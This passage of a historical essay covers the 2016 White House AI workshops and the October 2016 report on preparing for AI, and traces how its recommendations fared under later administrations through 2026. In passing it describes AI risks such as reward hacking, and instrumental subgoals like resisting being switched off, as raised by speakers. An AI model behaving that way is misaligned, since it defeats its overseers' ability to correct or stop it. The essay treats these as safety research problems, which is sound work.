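The third problem, scalable oversight, arises when designers know what they want but find it impractical to check often whether the system is doing it. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a mobile phone. It could ask the people in the office about every object it finds, but then it would save them little or no work. Amodei and his collaborators had begun experiments in which a program could request its true score only occasionally and had to learn from those few scores.

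The remaining two problems can occur even if the objective is right. A robot has to try things to learn, and safe exploration means preventing it from trying something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. The last problem is robustness to distributional shift, the difference between the conditions a system learned in and those it works in. A robot that learned to use harsh chemicals on a factory floor might use them in an office. The car in the construction zone has the same problem, and the danger is greatest if it fails without any sign that it has met something unfamiliar. Amodei hoped that systems could learn to notice such cases and respond cautiously, as a person might test an unknown chemical under controlled conditions.

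The paper was a review and a research agenda, and it offered few solutions. It described safety problems that researchers in ordinary machine learning could start on at once. Amodei told the audience that people at OpenAI had implemented a couple of its ideas in software within days.

### The "elephant in the room"

Amodei and his co-authors were also taking a side in an argument. Announcing their paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative", referring mainly to the debate about superintelligence.

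Horvitz had raised that subject in the first talk after the introductions on June 27. According to the notes, he amused the audience by calling superintelligence the "elephant in the room" and said it was the reason some people had come. He thought scientists should respond to the worries of the public and of the experts who shared them, but he did not say whether he found those worries reasonable. Microsoft's entry for the talk, Horvitz's *Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), confirms the date and occasion.

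Mallah argued that the numbers inside a learned model do not correspond neatly to the things people care about, so values wrong in only one respect could still lead to a very bad outcome. The robot and the vase are a mild example, since a system that gives something no weight will sacrifice it for the smallest gain elsewhere. He also warned of instrumental subgoals, steps that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. He said a system that explored the world freely might eventually learn about itself, which could lead to reward hacking or a loss of control. Nobody asked him about his talk in the discussion that followed.

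Amodei agreed with Mallah on more points than his tone suggested. On the recording, he described long-term concerns as "extreme versions of accident risk" and said it was "too early to work on this directly", which closely matches the notes. He did not know what future systems would look like, but he felt strongly that a principled approach to the safety of current systems was the right response to fears about distant ones.

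Andrew Ng, Amodei's former boss, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei replied that people could study overpopulation on Earth, and that much of what they learned might apply to Mars if anyone ever went there.

The disagreement is about how much of what researchers learn from current systems would apply to more advanced ones. A great advantage of Amodei's position is that researchers can experiment on existing systems and find out when their ideas are wrong. But he and his co-authors noted that a system may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. If so, some of the worst failures will not appear in the systems that are easiest to study, and the methods that work on those systems may not be enough.

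The attendee was surprised that almost everyone else at the event refused to take long-term risk seriously. Claire Le Goues, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who works on software bugs, said people should deal with existing problems before talking about Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. A government contractor was glad that officials weren't worried. The attendee thought none of the sceptics seemed to know the research on controlling advanced AI, but later admitted to a reader that they hadn't asked any of the sceptics about it.

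This is thin evidence about a whole audience. Between 70 and 100 people were watching at any one time, and the attendee had talked with about twelve who did not work for organisations concerned with extreme risks. A second witness, Conn, watched all four of the workshops announced in May and noticed how often researchers insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. In *Transcript*, the text of a podcast with Amodei, Conn (2016) said that the same researchers then brought up control, transparency and bias when describing their own work. She thought these issues mattered for advanced AI too. Conn and Mallah both worked for an institute that wanted more attention to long-term risk, so neither was neutral.

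How a researcher described a problem probably affected how colleagues received it. The attendee thought that much of the Google paper resembled earlier work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long studied superintelligence, but that mainstream researchers welcomed the ideas more readily in the paper's new wording. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the October report's treatment of the subject "very promising".

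### The fear of one accident

Many who dismissed superintelligence still worried about safety, partly because they feared the public's reaction to a failure. Moore said AI could soon save many lives, but that a single accident could lead to a freeze in research, because people notice one death and overlook the hundreds that a technology has prevented. He was thinking of the next 12 to 24 months. Researchers had already been through "AI winters", when funding and enthusiasm collapsed, and he told them they would gain or lose together.

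Moore wanted the trade-offs to be explicit. In one of his examples, a self-driving car could hit a deer to give its driver a slightly better chance of survival, and he said programmers would have to write down how many deer a human is worth. Slides from his talk support this part of the notes, listing odds of one in a million and one in ten million under the heading "Ethical dilemmas". Moore compared the choice to civil engineering, in which designers already have to assume how much to spend to save a life. When asked whose ethics the machines would follow, given that mostly white people in the United States and Britain were building them, he said society, regulators, manufacturers and human rights groups would have to decide together.

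On the public day, Grotto compared AI with genetically modified crops in Europe in the 1990s. He said the crops offered large economic and health benefits, but the public focused on a few health incidents that undermined trust in governments and producers, and the crops never became widespread. He concluded that developers should never assume people will see the benefits of a new technology. In the discussion that followed, someone pointed out that farmers had also opposed the crops because they feared for their livelihoods, and that workers might oppose automation for the same reason. This makes the comparison less flattering to the industry, because such opponents would have understood their own interests.

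Moore and Grotto gave developers a selfish reason to be careful, which was to avoid a public backlash. That may be more dependable than a moral reason, but a company could also avoid a backlash by hiding its failures, which would not prevent harm. The two also treated public alarm mainly as an error. An accident may be rare bad luck, but it may also be the first sign of a fault in every copy of a system, in which case a pause would be sensible.

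Someone asked John Launchbury, a director at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, whether countries racing to develop AI should go "slow and secure" or "fast and risky". The audience laughed, and he answered "fast and secure". But he then mentioned that secure designs for the internet had once existed and that an open, flexible one had taken off instead, which suggests that the secure design can lose in a race.

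## How did the workshops shape the October 2016 report, and what became of it?

The October report covers more than the workshops did. Its chapters deal with public benefit, the government's own use of AI, regulation, research, jobs, fairness, safety, and international affairs, including weapons. The report cites workshops or speakers for some points and other sources for others. The table groups the 23 recommendations by subject and lists the main sources named in the report's text around them.

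| Recommendations | Subject | Sources the drafters named |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | AI for public benefit; open government data | Washington talks; university projects |
| 3–4 | AI inside federal agencies | Federal programmes, such as a digital tutor for Navy recruits |
| 5–6 | Technical experts in regulation | RFI comments; existing staff exchanges |
| 7–9 | Cars, drones and air traffic control | Department of Transportation |
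| 10–12 | Tracking progress in AI | Researchers at workshops and meetings; surveys |
| 13 | Basic and long-term research | Furman's speech; calls at the workshops |
| 14 | The AI workforce | RFI comments; workshops |
| 15 | A second report, on jobs | Furman's speech; economic research |
| 16–17 | Fair decisions about individuals | Three workshops; ProPublica |
| 18 | Ethics in AI teaching | None |
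| 19 | Safety engineering | Pittsburgh workshop |
| 20–23 | International work, cybersecurity, weapons | State and Defense departments |

The workshops may have influenced the report without being credited. In Seattle, Crawford suggested that students learn ethics alongside programming, which is close to Recommendation 18, but the drafters may already have had the idea.

### What the drafters took from the workshops

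In the chapter on public good, the drafters cited slides from two Washington speakers, Elster on combat wounds and Smith on traffic lights. They also described efforts to count animals in tourists' photographs, plan patrols against poachers, and track sea turtles.

The National Science and Technology Council was less careful than the speakers. It wrote that AI at the Walter Reed military hospital was already speeding up healing and lowering costs, although the trial of Elster's wound-closing tool had not begun. It also gave a single figure, up to 25 percent, for Smith's savings in waiting time, energy and emissions, although waiting time fell by more than that in his first trial.

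Fairness and accountability came up at the workshops in Washington, Seattle and New York. Speakers often used the example of risk scores, which some American judges consult when they set bail or pass sentence and some prison officials consult when they decide on parole. ProPublica had published its evidence of racial bias in one such score the day before the Seattle workshop, and the timing probably helped make this the standard example. But White House reports on big data had already raised the general concern in 2014 and May 2016, so the workshops gave the drafters a vivid example of a problem they knew about.

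That case also helps explain Recommendation 17, which asked federal agencies to review the terms of their grants to state and local governments, so that any AI bought with the money would be reasonably transparent and backed by evidence that it was fair and worked. States and counties run most American courts and police forces, and federal agencies can't simply tell them which software to buy, but they can attach terms to grants. Those terms are much like the "many other levers" that Calo had talked about in Seattle.

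The report drew on a 2014 essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to explain how bias can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains a model to spot false names on its accounts. People who invent a name often choose a fanciful one, so the model learns to suspect any first name that appears only once in the data. Real names from a small ethnic group are also more likely to appear only once, so the model wrongly rejects more of them. This can happen even if the data represent the population perfectly. Checking the developers' motives wouldn't reveal the problem, which is a good reason to test results, as the report's Recommendation 16 proposed for federal agencies' own systems.

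Officials also asked researchers, at the workshops and in other meetings, how the government could tell that General AI was approaching. Some researchers would look for a single system that handled broader and messier jobs, such as a robot that did all the routine housework as well as a person. Others expected separate AI methods to merge until one method did the work of several. A third group would look for a solution to a specific problem, usually transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to learn others faster. The drafters imagined a program that, after learning to translate English into Spanish, could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

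Recommendations 10 to 12 follow from those answers. The AI subcommittee would keep a list of milestones and report to senior officials, the government would watch other countries, and companies would tell the government when a milestone was near. The report noted that most basic research was still public and that competition might make laboratories more secretive, but it left disclosure by companies voluntary.

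Furman's remark about not having enough AI appears in the section on research funding, just before Recommendation 13. Federal agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and officials had heard calls for more throughout the workshops. Researchers stood to gain from more funding, but the drafters also had an economic argument. A company that does basic research pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so companies do too little of it. The drafters cited estimates that research spending was between a quarter and a half of the level best for economic growth.

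The report's discussion of safety relied on the Pittsburgh workshop. It quoted the paper on the cleaning robot at length and repeated Moore's argument for extensive testing. Amodei and Moore had both spoken on the university's technical day, so the report drew on more than the official programme. It described much of machine learning as still a craft that depended on intuition, whereas aircraft and bridge builders had established theory and professional training. Recommendation 19 called on AI and safety specialists to develop a mature field of AI safety engineering.

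Even this recommendation may have had two sources. The Association for the Advancement of AI also proposed a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" in the RFI responses that MIRI excerpted. A Stephen Smith signed the association's comment, probably the same man who had spoken in Washington about the traffic lights.

### Where other sources counted for more

The drafters based their main claim about regulation on responses to the RFI. They reported a general consensus among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time", and that agencies could adapt existing rules where necessary. Most speakers in Seattle had said much the same, but the drafters did not cite them. Their footnote was to the September post by Felten and Lyons, who had led the work on the report.

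This was a consensus among people who had chosen to write in, including Google, Boeing and the US Chamber of Commerce, which all had commercial interests in the answer. But MIRI, which was far more worried about AI, also advised against "broad regulatory interventions". The Association for the Advancement of AI was more open to limits. It cited high-speed financial trading and said the government should consider whether, in some settings, machines should make decisions more slowly or on a smaller scale so that people could oversee them.

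The transport chapter builds on work the Department of Transportation was already doing. A rule allowing widespread commercial flights by small drones took effect on August 29. On September 20 the administration released a policy on automated vehicles with a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers. The chapter's own contribution was mostly about data. Airlines could share incident reports, but carmakers had no comparable system, and only fatal crashes were reported consistently. Without records of near misses, each company has to drive many more miles to show that its cars are safe. Recommendation 7 was for the department to help industry and researchers share such data.

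### The argument about superintelligence

The council's technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should address the security, privacy and safety risks it could already see, and invest in research on more advanced systems and how to manage them.

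The conclusion follows if the premise is true, because officials can adopt a policy that is best in both cases without estimating how likely the danger is.

In 2016 the premise had some support from the people most worried about AI. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics in its RFI response, and two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also in the cleaning-robot paper. MIRI also wanted technical research. If the pessimists and optimists were asking for similar research, the committee had little reason to settle their argument first.

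But they were not asking for the same amounts. A government that thought the danger likely would spend much more on learning to control advanced AI, and a budget has to specify how much. Recommendation 13 is a harder case because it would speed up AI research in general. That is good if Furman was right that the country had too little AI, but it could be a mistake if the fears are justified and nobody yet knows how to control the result. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, made a related point in an RFI response. He recalled that the mathematician I. J. Good had once estimated an ultraintelligent machine's economic value at a million times that of John Maynard Keynes, and had then added, "The sign is uncertain," meaning that the value could be negative.

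In its response, MIRI also proposed that governments encourage developers to cooperate, perhaps across borders, so that they would not race each other. This proposal makes much less sense if the danger is not real.

If General AI is decades away, a government can work on present problems and learn as it goes. Andrew Critch, also of MIRI, doubted that this would be enough. He thought nobody should develop a superintelligent machine the way machine learning researchers often work, by building something and seeing what happens. The theory would have to come first, and work on present risks might not produce it.

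### Reception

MIRI nevertheless found the October report's recommendations on General AI "reasonable". It had reason to be pleased, since the report described the problem fairly and supported research on it.

Other reviewers objected to what was missing. Alan Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at Edinburgh, recommended the report in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* and thought the drafters wise to set the "Singularity" aside, but said they had avoided some of the harder issues. He pointed out that doctors are responsible for their decisions and can't accept a machine's diagnosis without knowing the reasoning behind it. The drafters had admitted that such explanations were hard to get but had not discussed what to do about it. They had also said nothing about the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google collect. Bundy feared a period of mass unemployment,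 because AI might destroy jobs faster than society could adjust.

Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, compared the October report with reports from the European Parliament and the British House of Commons. They found no overall political vision in any of the three and wanted governments to lead, whereas they thought the American report relied heavily on the free market. They also complained that its drafters hoped to solve many ethical problems through transparency but recommended no specific ways to achieve it. The report did describe several methods, including testing a system on made-up cases and publishing details of its design, but none of its 23 recommendations would require anyone to use them. The administration also had only three months left in office to pursue any long-term vision.

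At about the same time, Crawford and Calo, who had each helped to organise a workshop, published a comment in *Nature*, *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016). It bears on Recommendation 16, though it was not a review of the report. According to Boing Boing's *AI's blind spot* (2016), they wrote that "there are no agreed methods" for assessing the sustained effects of AI on human populations. If so, agencies could not easily show that their systems were fair, however much care they took. Crawford and Calo also argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use, a view close to the technology committee's.

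### The companion plan and the December report

The White House published a second document on October 12, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, to guide federal research spending. Cath and colleagues noted that the plan dealt with the explanation problem in more detail, though only as a goal for research. The first Trump administration updated the plan in 2019, and the Biden administration updated it again in 2023.

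The White House published the economic report that Recommendation 15 called for, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), in December, on schedule. Obama had told *Wired* that most people worried less about the singularity than about the question "is my job going to be replaced by a machine?", as Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* recounted. The report addressed that question and partly answered Bundy as well. It predicted higher productivity, changing demand for skills, uneven effects across places and kinds of work, and the loss of some jobs, possibly for a long time if policy was poor. Drivers and cashiers were likely to lose their jobs or see them change, according to the report, but the size of the overall effect was uncertain and might be hardly noticeable or a serious shock.

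They proposed investing in AI, educating people for future jobs, and helping workers through the change. Cath and colleagues objected that the authors had called many of these policies "important regardless of AI-driven automation". The technology committee had also reasoned that when forecasts are poor, it is best to choose policies that are good either way. This reasoning works better for education than for superintelligence, because better schools are worth having however AI develops. Obama left office a month later, so the authors had no time to act on the proposals.

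### What later administrations kept and dropped

Some of the researchers who had criticised the October report looked at American policy again in *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021). They concluded that the United States in particular still needed to improve if it wanted ethical results from AI.

President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, went further than Recommendation 12, which had only called for companies to keep the government informed. The order opens with a list of dangers that includes discrimination, lost jobs and threats to national security. It imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

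On January 23, 2025, Trump signed an order that made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and gave officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan (reprinted by CustomsMobile). OSTP again invited written comments. *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance* (Nabil, 2025) was one response, from a foundation linked to a taxpayers' group. The plan was published in July and contained 103 recommendations.

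The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked how many of them the government had carried out by August 27, 2026. It found a finished public output for seven, partial implementation of 54 and work in progress on nine, and could not verify the other 33. Most of the evidence was documents and programmes, because an agency can publish guidance much more easily than it can get a power line built.

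Several ideas from 2016 survive in the new policy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, roughly as Recommendation 11 envisaged. The government is also bringing in technical experts, as in Recommendations 5 and 6, but from AI companies rather than the universities, research centres and state and local governments the drafters had in mind. Under the US Tech Force, nearly 30 AI companies can place about 1,000 employees in federal departments for two years each, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. This gives the government people who know the technology, but many will presumably return to companies that its decisions affect.

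Of the report's goals, fairness has fared worst. In 2016 the drafters wanted to use federal grants to get fairer systems into state and local government. In December 2025 Trump ordered a review to identify state AI laws that the administration might challenge, and he tied that review to federal grants, so the administration is now using grants to work against the drafters' goal. Pillsbury (2026) reported that the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

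On June 2, 2026, Trump signed another order, this one on security. AI companies can give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The National Security Agency, which had a seat on the 2016 subcommittee, will run classified tests. Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called this the administration's first direct involvement in testing such models before release. The arrangement is voluntary, and Alston & Bird, in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), stressed that the order rules out any licensing of models. Of these policies, this arrangement has come closest to Recommendation 12 as the drafters wrote it.

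The 2016 report reserved the word "superintelligence" for a speculative danger, but "Super Intelligence" is now the technology's official name. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with the new term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that he announced the force, under the director of national intelligence, days later. The new name is not evidence of what the systems can do, and the preference for light regulation has not changed. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that, at the unveiling, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

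### The 20-year forecast

In their letter opening the October report, Holdren and Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed humans' broadly applicable intelligence within 20 years. The forecast runs until October 2036, and about half of that period has passed.

The report's forecast that human-level AI was very unlikely by 2036 was more confident than its own evidence allowed. The report cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. To agree with the forecast, those researchers would have had to expect nearly all of that chance to fall in the last four years. The report also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. The drafters meant this partly as a warning against optimism about AI, but it applies just as well to a confident prediction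 that human-level AI won't arrive within 20 years.

Obama was also relaxed about the timing. In the *Wired* interview, which MIRI quoted, he said it was somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. He spoke of a timescale of three or five decades, and thought that "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do.

AI has now wholly or largely met two of the researchers' milestones. It can transfer between tasks, since one language model can translate between dozens of languages and also write poetry in Russian. Methods have largely merged too, and large neural networks do work that used to need many separate techniques. No robot can yet do all the housework as well as a person.

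In the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026), the president's economists still called all existing AI "narrow" because no system could do everything a person can. This definition is consistent, but it puts ChatGPT in the same class as a pocket calculator and obscures most of what has changed. By late 2026, the best models could often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

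The forecast could still come true, but "very unlikely" now looks far too strong. The drafters also misjudged how AI would progress, expecting each narrow task to keep needing its own methods. The technology committee's case for setting superintelligence aside relied on having decades to prepare, so it is weaker if there is less time.
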